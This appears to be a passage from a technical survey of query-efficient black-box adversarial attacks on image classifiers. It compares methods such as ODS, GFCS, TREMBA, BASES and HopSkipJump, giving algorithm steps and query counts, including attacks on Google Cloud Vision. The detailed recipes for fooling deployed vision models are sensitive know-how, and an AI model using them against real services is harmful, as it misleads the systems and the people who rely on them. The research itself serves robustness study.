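| Attack | Untargeted, ℓ2 | Targeted, ℓ2 | Untargeted, ℓ∞ | Targeted, ℓ∞ |
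|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 647 | 11,647 (96.7%) | 60 | 2,317 |
| SimBA-ODS | 237 | 2,843 (90.3%) | – | – |
| ODS-RGF | 144 | 1,285 | 78 | 1,242 (97.7%) |

Under ℓ2, ODS-RGF used 4.5 times fewer queries than Square Attack in untargeted attacks and 9 times fewer in targeted ones. SimBA-ODS also used few queries, but it failed on nearly a tenth of the images in targeted attacks. If those images were among the harder ones, the failures partly explain its low average query count.

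In untargeted attacks under ℓ∞, Square Attack needed fewer queries than ODS-RGF (60 versus 78). Tashiro and colleagues suggest that a good gradient estimate helps less under ℓ∞ because each step keeps only the sign of the estimate at each pixel. Square Attack also needs only one query per proposal, whereas ODS-RGF needs 11 to estimate the gradient from ten directions, so 60 queries allow only about five estimates.

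Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, that the two attacks did not have the same information, because ODS-RGF used four surrogate models and Square Attack used none. They gave Square Attack the same surrogates in the simplest way: the attacker first builds an adversarial example on the surrogates, then runs Square Attack from it only if the example fails to fool the target. In targeted ℓ∞ attacks, this hybrid succeeded on every image with an average of 117 queries, about a tenth of ODS-RGF's 1,242.

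That comparison is uneven in the other direction, because the hybrid starts from a transfer example and ODS-RGF starts from the original image. ODS-RGF can also start from transfer examples, and Tashiro and colleagues tested this against an attack called TREMBA in a different experiment. TREMBA uses surrogates to train a network that turns a short code into a perturbation, then searches over codes by querying the target model. It needs a separate network for each target class. In targeted attacks from transfer examples, ODS-RGF averaged 634 queries on VGG19 to TREMBA's 975, but it needed more queries than TREMBA on three other classifiers, most clearly on MobileNetV2 (2,006 to 1,163). Running ODS-RGF from transfer examples on the images and surrogates that Suya and colleagues used would separate the effect of the starting point from the effect of the directions.

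### Starting points for white-box attacks

ODS also helps when the attacker has the target's gradients. White-box attacks such as PGD often restart from several random points near the image, but these points have nearly the same logits. Tashiro and colleagues instead draw w once per restart and take two steps that increase w · f(x) before the attack begins. On a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attacks, the mean pairwise distance between the starting points' logits was 6.41, compared with 0.38 for uniform noise. With 20 restarts and equal computation, PGD reduced the accuracy of another such model to 44.45% when it started from ODS points and to 46.06% when it started from random ones. A tuned version reached 44.00% with 3,000 gradient computations per image, while MultiTargeted, an attack that aims each restart at a different wrong class, had reached 44.03% with 180,000. A random output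 direction can lead to a poor local optimum, so the first ODS restart is sometimes worse than a random one, and the method relies on several restarts. For one of six published defences, ODS lowered the measured accuracy from 56.49% to 39.52%. *Initializing Perturbations in Multiple Directions for Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) adapted the idea for training a model on adversarial examples made in a single gradient step. Varied starting points give the model a wider range of these examples.

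### Following the loss or ignoring it

Lord and colleagues point out that the surrogate gradient is a special case of ODS. For the margin loss, it is the ODS direction with a weight of +1 on the runner-up class, −1 on the true class, and 0 on all others. A random weight vector w with 1,000 entries is nearly perpendicular to this one, with a typical cosine of about 0.03. An ordinary ODS direction is therefore determined mostly by classes that do not appear in the current loss.

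The surrogate gradient is the better first guess if the two models agree about those two classes. If they disagree, it provides no other direction to try, because it is always the same vector for a given image. Repeated ODS draws can correct the surrogate's class weights, as in the three-class example, where the best direction gave the true class a weight of −0.4 instead of −1.

The same formula gives the number of queries this correction takes. Suppose the true gradient's projection onto the row space has 30% of the gradient's length, and the surrogate gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient. An average over uniform ODS directions needs about 125 queries to reach a cosine of 0.1, which the surrogate gradient achieves without any queries. But with more queries, the ODS estimate can approach 0.3, the limit for any direction in the row space.

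Tashiro and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared directions that follow the loss with directions that don't. They tested both in the Boundary Attack, a hard-label attack that starts from a misclassified image and gradually shrinks the change. One version used ODS directions, and the other used MultiTargeted-style directions, which raise the score of one randomly chosen wrong class and lower that of the true class. After 1,000 queries, the median untargeted ℓ2 change was 7.57 with ODS and 7.65 with the MultiTargeted directions. After 10,000 queries, it was 0.57 with ODS, while the MultiTargeted version had levelled off at 2.01.

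They say this is because MultiTargeted explores a limited subspace. That subspace is only one dimension smaller than the full space of possible weights, since it is spanned by the differences between the true class and each of the 999 others. But every MultiTargeted direction puts half of its squared weight on the true class, so the directions resemble one another and repeat the same error whenever the surrogate is wrong about that class.

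ODS has a similar weakness on a larger scale, since it can't reach parts of the gradient outside the surrogate's row space. Tashiro and colleagues suspected this when SimBA-ODS saved hardly any queries in targeted attacks with surrogates trained on unrelated classes. They suggested switching temporarily to random noise whenever the search stops making progress. Lord and colleagues used ODS as the fallback in their attack, which tries the surrogate gradients first and draws ODS directions only when none of them raises the target model's loss.

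## How few queries suffice when a similar model is available?

With a single surrogate, Lord and colleagues' attack, GFCS ("Gradient First, Coimage Second"), needed a median of 4 to 18 queries on three ImageNet classifiers. The coimage is the row space of the surrogate's Jacobian, from which the attacker draws the ODS directions.

### Gradients first, ODS as the fallback

GFCS keeps SimBA's accept-or-reject search and changes only the source of the directions.

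1. Take the leading class and the runner-up from the target's current scores.
2. Pick a surrogate at random from those not yet tried at this point. On it, compute the gradient of the margin between these two classes and scale it to length one.
3. Query the target after a step of length 2 along this direction. If the loss has not risen, query a step the opposite way. Project both candidates back into the budget.
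4. If a step raised the target's loss, keep it, make all surrogates available again and return to step 1.
5. If every surrogate gradient has failed, draw ODS directions, each from a randomly chosen surrogate, until one raises the loss. Then return to step 1.

The attack uses the target's scores to choose which two classes the surrogate gradient should separate. If another class becomes the runner-up on the target, the direction changes too, which cannot happen in a pure transfer attack.

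Lord and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 2,000 correctly classified ImageNet images per target, with an ℓ2 budget of √(0.001·D) and a limit of 10,000 queries. As surrogates, they used either ResNet-152 alone or the four models from the main ODS experiments. The table gives the median number of queries with ResNet-152 alone.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF, its own settings | 128 | 62 | 282 |
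| P-RGF, ODS-RGF's settings | 48 | 16 | 90 |
| ODS-RGF | 44 | 33 | 77 |
| SimBA-ODS, steps of 0.2 | 117 | 91.5 | 275 |
| SimBA-ODS, steps of 2 | 15 | 11 | 36 |
| GFCS, steps of 2 | 6 | 4 | 18 |

GFCS succeeded on 99.90%, 99.85% and 98.60% of the images, so even on Inception-v3 it failed on only 28 of the 2,000.

An attack can reach a median of four queries without a very accurate surrogate. Four queries allow at most four steps of length 2. On Inception-v3, the white-box attack of Chen and colleagues moved the image by only 0.37. If ResNet-50 is about as easy to fool, a surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.05 to the true gradient would be enough, since four steps would move the image 4 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.4 along the true gradient.

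The fallback matters when no surrogate gradient raises the target's loss, because the attack would otherwise end there. With ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, removing the fallback reduced the success rate to 58.55% on VGG-16, 75.90% on ResNet-50 and 38.25% on Inception-v3. With four surrogates and no fallback, the rates were 98.65%, 96.50% and 80.20%, so additional surrogates can recover much of the lost success. They also halved the median number of queries on Inception-v3 for the full attack, which includes the fallback, from 18 to 9.

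Most images needed ten queries or fewer and hardly any ODS directions. Falling back on ODS allowed some attacks to succeed that would otherwise have failed, but for those images the attacker typically used about ten times as many queries on ODS directions as on gradients.

The ablation compares ODS with no fallback, so it does not show that ODS is the best fallback. Low-frequency waves might also have rescued many of the attacks. Lord and colleagues point to a similar attack from 2020 that falls back on RGF with random directions, and they attribute its much poorer results to this choice. The two attacks also differ in other ways, so a cleaner test would change only the fallback within GFCS.

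In targeted attacks on 1,000 images, with four surrogates and random target classes, GFCS kept a large lead over SimBA-ODS. More than half of the images now needed at least one ODS direction, so the surrogate gradient is evidently less dependable when the attacker must reach a particular class.

### How much did ODS-RGF owe to its settings?

The same experiments retested ODS-RGF's advantage over P-RGF, which Tashiro and colleagues had attributed to more precise gradient estimates. The methods' default settings also differ. Cheng and colleagues set P-RGF to use five times as many directions per estimate as ODS-RGF and to take longer steps.

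When Lord and colleagues gave P-RGF the same settings as ODS-RGF, its median query count on ResNet-50 fell from 62 to 16, about half of ODS-RGF's 33. The new settings also reduced ODS-RGF's lead from 84 queries to 4 on VGG-16 and from 205 to 13 on Inception-v3. With four surrogates, the retuned P-RGF needed fewer queries than ODS-RGF on both ResNet-50 (24 versus 44) and Inception-v3 (60 versus 77).

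The number of queries per estimate explains part of this pattern. ODS-RGF uses 11 queries for each estimate, so its medians of 44, 33 and 77 correspond to four, three and seven steps. A P-RGF step without sampling takes about three queries. P-RGF probably skipped sampling most often on ResNet-50, the target most similar to the surrogate.

For untargeted ℓ2 attacks at equal settings, neither ODS-RGF nor the attack it is compared with is consistently better on a typical image, so the lower query counts of ODS-RGF are not evidence that diversification itself caused the reduction.

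Several earlier findings still hold. ODS directions move the target's outputs about ten times as far as noise does, and this measurement does not depend on any attack's settings. Medians also don't reflect performance on the hardest images, where ODS-RGF did well. With one surrogate on Inception-v3, it failed on one image out of 2,000, while the retuned P-RGF failed on 20. Under a smaller ℓ2 budget of 5, GFCS was still the most efficient attack at low query counts, but with one surrogate its success rate levelled off slightly below that of ODS-RGF. Lord and colleagues suggest using ODS-RGF as the fallback in GFCS to remove most of the remaining failures. The retest also does not settle how the methods compare on targeted attacks, where Tashiro and colleagues had found ODS-RGF's widest lead.

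Step length had an even larger effect on SimBA-ODS. Lengthening the steps from 0.2 to 2 cut its medians by a factor of about eight on all three targets. Steps of 0.2 are cautious for an ℓ2 budget of 12.3, because if successive steps are nearly perpendicular, it takes about 3,800 of them to use up the budget, compared with 38 steps of length 2. With the longer steps, SimBA-ODS had lower medians than ODS-RGF on every target, reversing their earlier order.

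GFCS without its surrogate gradients is SimBA-ODS with steps of 2, so comparing the last two rows of the table shows what the gradients contribute. Trying them first cut the median query count by a factor of 2 to 2.75. On VGG-16, longer steps cut the median nearly eightfold and the gradients cut it a further 2.5-fold, taking it from 117 queries to 6. Lord and colleagues conclude that earlier attacks used transfer too cautiously.

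Lord and colleagues also corrected a flaw in some earlier code, which fed Inception-v3's larger images directly to surrogates built for 224 by 224 pixels. The surrogates run on these images without an error, but every feature appears at the wrong scale. They added a resizing step to all the attacks they ran, so their Inception-v3 results are not directly comparable with older ones.

### Why a fixed list of directions falls short

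Lord and colleagues built a variant called SimBA-PCA to test whether a surrogate is useful only because it reveals directions that work on most images. If so, an attacker could compute a good list of directions once and reuse it. To build the list, the researchers collected gradients of random class scores on a sample of images, stacked them as the columns of a matrix, and computed its singular vectors, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the collected gradients they capture. SimBA then worked through the same list for every image.

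The list beat both single pixels and the principal components of the photographs themselves, but it did no better than low-frequency cosine waves, which require no model. GFCS needed far fewer queries than any of these fixed sets. Gradients for different images therefore seem to share little more than smoothness. A surrogate is useful because it supplies the gradient at the current image, and this gradient changes as the attack proceeds.

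Lord and colleagues infer that surrogates are probably necessary for such low query counts. The experiment supports this only for SimBA with a single fixed set of perpendicular directions. Square Attack, which uses neither a surrogate nor such a set, is considerably more efficient than SimBA.

### LeBA: retraining the surrogate during the attack

GFCS never changes its surrogate, although every answer from the target shows how the two models differ. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) uses these answers to retrain the surrogate during the attack. Its method, LeBA (Learnable Black-Box Attack), extends SimBA++, a simpler attack whose surrogate stays fixed.

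Once every 20 rounds, SimBA++ runs ten steps of a transfer attack on the surrogate, with momentum and smoothed gradients, and tests the result on the target. In the other rounds, it adds or subtracts a small blurred spot, as in SimBA. The spot is more likely to land on pixels where the surrogate gradient is large. SimBA+ is the same attack without the transfer steps.

LeBA stores the query results and updates the surrogate after every 24 of them. Suppose a query changed the image from x to x′, and the target's probability for the true class went from P to P′. To first order, log P′ − log P is the inner product of the change with the target's gradient. If h is the surrogate's gradient of the same log-probability, it should predict the same difference, so the main training loss is the average of

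[h · (x′ − x) − γ(log P′ − log P)]².

The factor γ allows for gradients of different lengths on the two models, and the attacker adjusts it during the attack. Another term pulls the surrogate's probabilities towards the target's. Because h is already a derivative, training has to differentiate through a gradient computation.

Yang and colleagues ran untargeted ℓ2 attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The table gives the average number of queries over successful attacks. SimBA also uses blurred spots here so that it shares the smoothness prior.

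| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 875 | 874 | 423 |
| SimBA+ | 725 | 717 | 366 |
| SimBA++ | 296 | 187 | 166 |
| LeBA | 244 | 179 | 146 |
| Square Attack | 352 | 401 | 142 |

Most of the reduction in queries comes from the transfer moves, which cut the average on Inception-v3 by 59%. Retraining the surrogate cut it by another 18% on Inception-v3, 12% on VGG-16 and 5% on ResNet-50. Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, did slightly better than LeBA on VGG-16.

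To check that the surrogate had learned something about the target and not only about the images, Yang and colleagues froze it after the first 1,000 images and attacked 1,000 new ones. On Inception-v3, the attack averaged 151 queries with the frozen surrogate and 183 with the original. There was almost no benefit on VGG-16, where the averages were 96 and 99.

LeBA needs no separate training set, but preparing it takes queries. Attacking the first 1,000 images on Inception-v3 took roughly 300,000 queries, if each of the six or so failures counts as 10,000. An attacker with only a few images cannot spread these queries over many attacks. In the comparison by Lord and colleagues, LeBA first trained on 1,000 other images and then had medians of 8 queries on VGG-16 and 27 on Inception-v3. SimBA++, the version without learning, had medians of 30 and 59, so learning helped a lot on typical images,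 but GFCS had medians of 6 and 18 with no training.

Learning the target's gradients saves more queries than learning its probabilities. On Inception-v3, LeBA averaged 258 queries with the gradient term alone, 277 with the probability term alone and 244 with both. This is plausible because the attack uses the surrogate mainly for its gradients. The benefit of learning also depends on the initial surrogate. With VGG-16, the average was 338 queries with learning and 337 without it, although Yang and colleagues conclude that their training method is not sensitive to the choice of surrogate.

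### TREMBA: searching a learned space of perturbations

In TREMBA, one of the attacks that Tashiro and colleagues compared with ODS-RGF, all the learning happens before the first query. Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, built its generator from two networks. An encoder compresses the image into a short code z, and a decoder D turns the code into the perturbation

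δ = ε·tanh(D(z)).

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every code gives a change within the ℓ∞ budget, and the attacker never has to project the change back into it. Training adjusts both networks until the perturbations fool four surrogates. To attack a new target, the attacker starts from the image's code z and runs NES on z instead of on the pixels.

The method requires considerable training beforehand. Huang and Zhang used 49,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, and targeting every ImageNet class would take 1,000 generators, one per class. Once trained, a generator works for any number of images and target models without further training.

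The savings were largest in targeted attacks. With "tench" (a fish) as the target class and ε = 0.03125, TREMBA averaged between 853 and 1,210 queries on four ImageNet classifiers, compared with 10,276 to 14,418 for NES on the pixels and 2,262 to 10,048 for P-RGF started from an adversarial example for the surrogates. These averages include a penalty for failures, based on the limit of 50,000 queries. In untargeted attacks, TREMBA needed between 61 and 183 queries.

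A smaller search space alone does not explain this. AutoZOOM, an earlier attack, also searches over short codes, but its networks learn only to reconstruct images. It succeeded on 26% to 32% of the images in the tench experiment, while TREMBA succeeded on at least 96%. TREMBA's perturbations for this class contain patterns resembling fish scales. Huang and Zhang argue that different networks respond to such patterns in similar ways, whereas PGD's noise-like perturbations depend more on the individual network.

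On Google Cloud Vision, TREMBA changed the top label of nine out of ten images with an average of 8 queries, while NES changed seven with an average of 245. Ten images are too few for a precise comparison, but the difference in queries is large.

### BASES: reweighting an ensemble

*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) presents BASES, an attack that trains no network and searches over only 20 numbers, which are the weights on 20 pretrained surrogates. Each set of weights yields one perturbation. The TREMBA codes that the paper uses for comparison have 1,568 dimensions.

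1. Give all surrogates equal weights. Run ten steps of PGD against the weighted sum of their losses, and send the result to the target.
2. If the attack fails, pick one surrogate. Make one copy of the weights in which its weight is 0.005 higher and another in which it is 0.005 lower, then rescale both copies to add up to 1.
3. Run PGD for each copy and query the target with both results.
4. Keep the copy that did better on the target, and continue with the next surrogate.

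Cai and colleagues ran targeted ℓ∞ attacks on 1,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255, or about 0.063. They stopped BASES after 50 queries and the other attacks after 500. The table gives the average number of queries, with success rates in brackets.

| Attack | Surrogates | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | 4 | 92 (89.2%) | 70 (90.5%) | 100 (85.1%) |
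| GFCS | 20 | 101 (89.1%) | 76 (95.2%) | 86 (92.9%) |
| BASES | 20 | 3.0 (95.9%) | 1.8 (99.4%) | 1.8 (99.7%) |

Cai and colleagues adapted GFCS to the ℓ∞ budget and tuned its step length, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the gap. A BASES query takes far more computation to produce than a GFCS query, because it tests the outcome of ten steps against all 20 surrogates at once rather than a single gradient step on one surrogate.

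Ensemble transfer alone accounts for much of the result. The first query, with equal weights, already succeeded on 75.5% of the images for DenseNet-121 and about 54% for VGG-19. In untargeted attacks, it succeeded on more than 94%.

Cai and colleagues also started Square Attack from the first queries that had failed on DenseNet-121. It succeeded on 33.9% of these images within 500 queries, which raised total success to 83.8%, whereas BASES reached 99.4% within 50 queries. When the first query fails, changing the ensemble's perturbation is therefore much more effective than searching over squares of pixels.

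It is less clear that the weights are responsible for the success. Each update changes a weight by only a tenth of its initial value. The published algorithm also appears to start each PGD run from the previous perturbation, so later queries would benefit from extra optimisation on the surrogates as well as new weights. Running the same number of steps with equal weights throughout would separate the two effects.

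BASES requires substantial computing time and a large collection of models. Preparing one query took about 18 seconds with 20 surrogates on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, compared with 2.4 seconds with four. At three queries per image, the 20-surrogate attack takes under a minute, which is worthwhile for an attacker who faces a strict query limit. Smaller ensembles were clearly weaker. With four surrogates, BASES still beat TREMBA at low query counts, but TREMBA did better when both could make more queries.

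The ensemble also contained models from the same family as every target in the table: VGG-13 and VGG-16 for VGG-19, DenseNet-161 and DenseNet-201 for DenseNet-121, and ResNeXt-101 for ResNeXt-50. The averages of two or three queries therefore apply when the attacker has models very similar to the target. The test on Google Cloud Vision gives some evidence beyond this case, since the service's architecture and labels were unknown. BASES changed the top label of 91 of 100 images there with 2.9 queries on average, though these attacks were untargeted.

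### CG-Attack and MCG: learning a distribution

TREMBA's training yields one perturbation for each code, whereas CG-Attack learns a probability distribution over perturbations for a given image, from which the attacker can draw as many candidates as needed. Zheng and colleagues describe its model as a c-Glow, an invertible network that turns random noise into samples, with the image as an additional input. The network learns this distribution from surrogates before the attack. According to *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026), the attacker then keeps some of the learned parameters and adjusts the rest using the target's responses. The idea is that the distribution's general shape carries over between models even when its details differ.

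MCG extends this with meta-learning, which trains a model on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from little data. The training tasks are attacks on surrogates and the new task is attacking the target, so a few queries should be enough to adapt the generator. Both attacks need a training phase on surrogates to achieve their low query counts, and MCG needs further training to make the generator adaptable.

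Song and colleagues ran both attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with a limit of 100 queries. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, and Swin and DeiT are transformers.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin | DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Attack | 43.99% | 22.19% | 19.54% | 16.31% |
| MCG | 82.62% | 49.39% | 23.82% | 26.59% |

On ResNet-50, MCG's successful attacks took only 4.16 queries on average, close to GFCS's medians. On Swin, it succeeded less than a third as often, and its successful attacks took 31 queries, probably because perturbations learned from one group of models suit newer architectures less well. Song and colleagues ran these attacks as baselines for their own method, which edits the picture in natural ways instead of adding bounded noise, so they had less reason to tune the baselines. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, MCG is the strongest score-based attack.

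### PriSM: seeding and steering existing searches

*PriSM* (Ntais and Avgerinos, 2026, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) adds surrogate information to two existing search algorithms. Neither attack requires training a new network. *PriSM* is unrelated to PRISM ("partial information substitute model"), an attack from *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019).

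The Transfer-Guided Evolutionary Attack (TGEA) builds on CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws candidates from a Gaussian distribution and reshapes the distribution around the best ones. TGEA starts this search from perturbations that already work on the surrogate. With Ntais and Avgerinos's code repository, the attacker can produce these by running several standard attacks, such as PGD, on the surrogate, or by running a genetic algorithm on it until the candidates are both strong and varied. Neither method queries the target model.

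The Saliency-Guided Square Attack (SGSA) uses the surrogate's gradients to map the image's vulnerable regions. It then places Square Attack's squares at random, with a higher probability in more vulnerable regions. The squares are small in the most sensitive regions and larger elsewhere. If the map does not help because the surrogate is too different from the target, the attack returns to uniform random positions. GFCS guards against the same problem by falling back to ODS.

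On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, both attacks needed 30% to 60% fewer queries than baselines without surrogate information. SGSA was more query-efficient, while TGEA had higher success rates. According to the paper's abstract, they are competitive with the best attacks that combine transfer and queries, but according to the repository, they set a new state of the art.

A reduction of 30% to 60% is small next to the savings from GFCS or BASES, although the baselines and settings differ. SGSA's saving may be smaller because its map shows where to change the image but not in which direction. The LeBA experiments are consistent with this. On Inception-v3, using the surrogate only to choose pixels, as SimBA+ does, reduced the average query count by 17%, and adding perturbations optimised on the surrogate reduced it by a further 59%.

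Ntais and Avgerinos conclude that different kinds of surrogate information need different search strategies. They argue that knowing where the decision boundary lies suits a broad evolutionary search, while knowing how the loss varies across the image suits a local search such as Square Attack. The trade-off between TGEA and SGSA fits this view, but the underlying algorithms might show the same trade-off without a surrogate. Giving each search the other's surrogate information would distinguish the two explanations.

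## What changes when the target returns only a label?

In a hard-label attack, the answer to each query amounts to a single sign:

φ(x′) = +1 if x′ fools the target, and −1 if it does not.

Around a correctly classified image x, a small step σu almost never changes the class, so φ(x + σu) and φ(x) are both −1. The finite difference is zero in every direction, whatever the gradient is. More queries don't help, because there is no noise to average out.

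In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues estimated the missing scores from the labels of many altered copies of an image, so their label-only attack needed millions of queries. Later attacks instead use the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. At a point on this boundary, a tiny step in a random direction changes the label about half the time. These attacks start from an image that already fools the target model, such as a photograph of the target class, and move it closer to the original while staying near the boundary. Since the attacker has an adversarial image from the beginning, papers usually report how far that image still is from the original after a fixed number of queries.

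### Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump

Boundary Attack, which Wieland Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a random walk. In each round, the attacker takes a random sideways step, then a small step towards the original image, and keeps the new image only if it still fools the target.

If the boundary is locally flat, only the component of a sideways step perpendicular to the boundary makes room for a step inwards. For a random step of length η in D dimensions, this component is typically about η/√D, and half the time it points the wrong way.

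*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) points out that Boundary Attack discards the information in its rejected proposals. HopSkipJumpAttack uses every label to estimate the normal to the decision boundary. One round starts from a point xₜ on the boundary and goes as follows.

1. Draw B random directions u_b of length one and query xₜ + δu_b for each.
2. Compute n̂ = (1/B) · Σ φ(xₜ + δu_b) · u_b.
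3. Move the image along n̂, further into the region where the target errs.
4. Return to the boundary by a binary search on the line towards the original image.

A direction that leads to the adversarial side enters the sum unchanged, and one that leads to the other side enters with its sign reversed. This is the RGF estimate with each slope replaced by its sign. The loss of information is surprisingly small. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, show that with q perpendicular random directions, the average squared cosine between a sign-based estimate and the gradient is

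[2(q − 1)/π + 1] / D,

compared with q/D when the attacker knows the slopes. For q = 50 and a 224 by 224 image, the cosine falls from 0.018 to 0.015. A label at the boundary is therefore worth almost as much as a score, and most of the extra cost of a hard-label attack comes from reaching the boundary and staying there.

To estimate the normal to the decision boundary from labels alone, the attacker has to be very close to the boundary. In an input space of D dimensions, a random probe of length δ typically moves only about δ/√D along the normal, so if the boundary is much further away than that, all the probes return the same label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that the boundary's curvature biases the estimate unless δ shrinks in proportion to 1/D. *PopSkipJump* (2021), which extends their attack to classifiers with random outputs, gives the settings as δ = d/D and a binary search that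 stops at a width of d/D^1.5, where d is the current distance to the original image. Narrowing an interval of length d to this width takes about 26 queries for a 224 by 224 RGB image.

At d = 10, δ for these probes is about 0.00007, but the smallest possible change to one value in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004. An attacker who can only upload such images needs longer probes.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that, if the attacker knew the true normal at every step and used suitable step sizes, the line from the original image to xₜ would become perpendicular to the boundary. The line is perpendicular at the nearest boundary point, but it can be at other boundary points too. Their attack, HopSkipJump, can send all the probes of a round together, while Boundary Attack must wait for each result before making its next proposal.

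### Measuring the distance along a ray

Another way to restore a usable signal is to replace the label by a distance. For a direction θ, let

r(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 at which x + λθ/‖θ‖ fools the target.

If the boundary is smooth, this ray distance r changes gradually with the direction θ. The attacker searches for the direction with the smallest r, and the best adversarial example lies at that distance along it.

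A toy example shows how many queries it takes to measure r. Suppose an image has two pixel values, a and b are the changes to them, and the target errs whenever 3a + 4b ≥ 12. The boundary along θ = (1, 0) is at distance r(θ) = 4, but the attacker knows only that distance 10 fools the target. A query at 5 also fools it, queries at 2.5 and 3.75 do not, and a query at 4.375 does, so the boundary lies between 3.75 and 4.375. Each query halves the interval, so 14 queries in total determine r(θ) to within 0.001.

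To measure a slope, the attacker turns the direction θ slightly, say to (1, 0.1), and uses another 14 queries to find that the distance r is now 3.55. With 50 directions, one gradient estimate takes 14 + 50 × 14 = 714 queries, compared with 51 for RGF with scores. OPT, an early attack that worked this way, needed about 20,000 queries per image. The binary search is also reliable only over a short interval, because a ray can cross the boundary more than once.

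Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, noticed that one query is enough to find the sign of the slope. The attacker tests the new direction at the old distance. In the example, distance 4 along (1, 0.1) is the point (3.98, 0.40), where 3a + 4b is 13.5. The target errs there, so the new ray must have met the boundary before distance 4, and r has fallen. Along (1, −0.1) the sum is 10.3 and the target is still correct, so r has risen. The estimate is

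ĝ = (1/q) · Σᵢ sign(r(θ + σuᵢ) − r(θ)) · uᵢ.

With 50 directions, the gradient estimate takes 14 + 50 = 64 queries instead of 714. The attacker then moves θ against ĝ, choosing the step size by a line search, and measures r again. In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Sign-OPT needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than OPT.

The paper's convergence theorem bounds the expected length of the gradient of r after T steps by a term of order √(D/T) plus a term of order D/√q. The second term does not shrink as T grows, so the bound becomes small only if q is much larger than D².

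HopSkipJump tends to find smaller perturbations than Sign-OPT early in the search, but larger ones later. Cheng, Singh and colleagues saw this in their comparison, and Ma and colleagues saw it again on Inception-v4. There, the mean ℓ2 distance was 75.4 for HopSkipJump and 86.7 for Sign-OPT after 1,000 queries, and 11.6 and 8.8 respectively after 10,000.

### Better proposals for the boundary walk

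Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT all use random directions (the proposals, the probes and the vectors uᵢ, respectively), and a prior can guide the choice of these directions. When the target returns only a label, the prior has to predict the boundary's normal at the current image, which may be far from the original image. But this normal is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, so surrogate gradients and ODS directions can approximate it just as they approximate the gradient of the margin loss.

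The biased boundary attack of Thomas Brunner and colleagues (2019) biases Boundary Attack's proposals towards low-frequency noise, certain regions of the image, and a surrogate gradient. In Ma and colleagues' tests on Inception-v4, the attack with one surrogate reached a distance of 38.8 after 1,000 queries, roughly half HopSkipJump's 75.4. After 10,000 queries, HopSkipJump had the smaller distance, 11.6 compared with 14.2. Ma and colleagues criticise such attacks for setting the surrogate's weight by hand, which leaves them unable to respond well when the surrogate's gradient is far from the true one.

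Tashiro and colleagues introduced Boundary-ODS in 2020. Its only change to Boundary Attack is to replace Gaussian noise with an ODS direction. They tested it on 300 ImageNet images, with ResNet-50 as the target and the same four surrogates as in their score-based experiments. The table gives median ℓ2 distances.

| Attack | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Untargeted, 5,000 | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 1,000 | Targeted, 5,000 | Targeted, 10,000 |
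|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 45.07 | 11.46 | 4.30 | 73.94 | 41.88 | 27.05 |
| HopSkipJump | 14.86 | 3.50 | 1.79 | 65.88 | 33.98 | 18.25 |
| Sign-OPT | 21.73 | 3.98 | 2.01 | 68.75 | 36.93 | 22.43 |
| Boundary-ODS | 7.57 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 27.24 | 6.84 | 3.76 |

After 10,000 queries, ODS had cut Boundary Attack's distance by a factor of more than seven in both settings. Boundary Attack was the least efficient of the three older attacks, but with ODS it needed fewer than 3,500 queries to reach the distances those attacks reached after 10,000. For comparison with the score-based results, the usual ℓ2 budget for these images is 12.3. After 1,000 queries in the untargeted setting, Boundary-ODS had brought more than half of the images within that budget, and HopSkipJump had not.

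The comparison with HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT mixes the effect of surrogate models with the effect of the base attack, since those two attacks had no surrogates. Testing HopSkipJump with ODS would show how much a better base attack adds.

Tashiro and colleagues also trained five small surrogates on 100 ImageNet classes that did not overlap with the classes under attack. With these, Boundary-ODS reached 0.98 in untargeted attacks and 8.39 in targeted ones after 10,000 queries, still well ahead of HopSkipJump. SimBA-ODS, by contrast, saved hardly any queries in targeted attacks when its surrogates were trained on unrelated classes. One possible reason is that its baseline, SimBA-DCT, already searches among smooth directions, whereas Boundary Attack uses plain noise. Even a poor surrogate could then improve on Boundary Attack by supplying smoother directions.

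### Image and history priors in HopSkipJump

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023) introduced DBA-GP in *Boosting Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Gradient Priors*. The method needs no surrogate model. They adapted the two priors of Ilyas and colleagues to HopSkipJump and found that both needed changing.

The spatial prior holds less well across edges. On 50 ImageNet images, neighbouring pixels were less likely to have gradients of the same sign when their values differed sharply. Liu and colleagues therefore smooth each random probe with a joint bilateral filter, which averages the noise over nearby pixels but gives little weight to those whose values in a guide image are very different from that of the pixel being smoothed. The noise stays smooth within a region such as the sky but can change abruptly at its edge.

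They apply the time prior in reverse. When the current estimate n̂ is similar to recent ones, the attacker uses

2n̂ − p,

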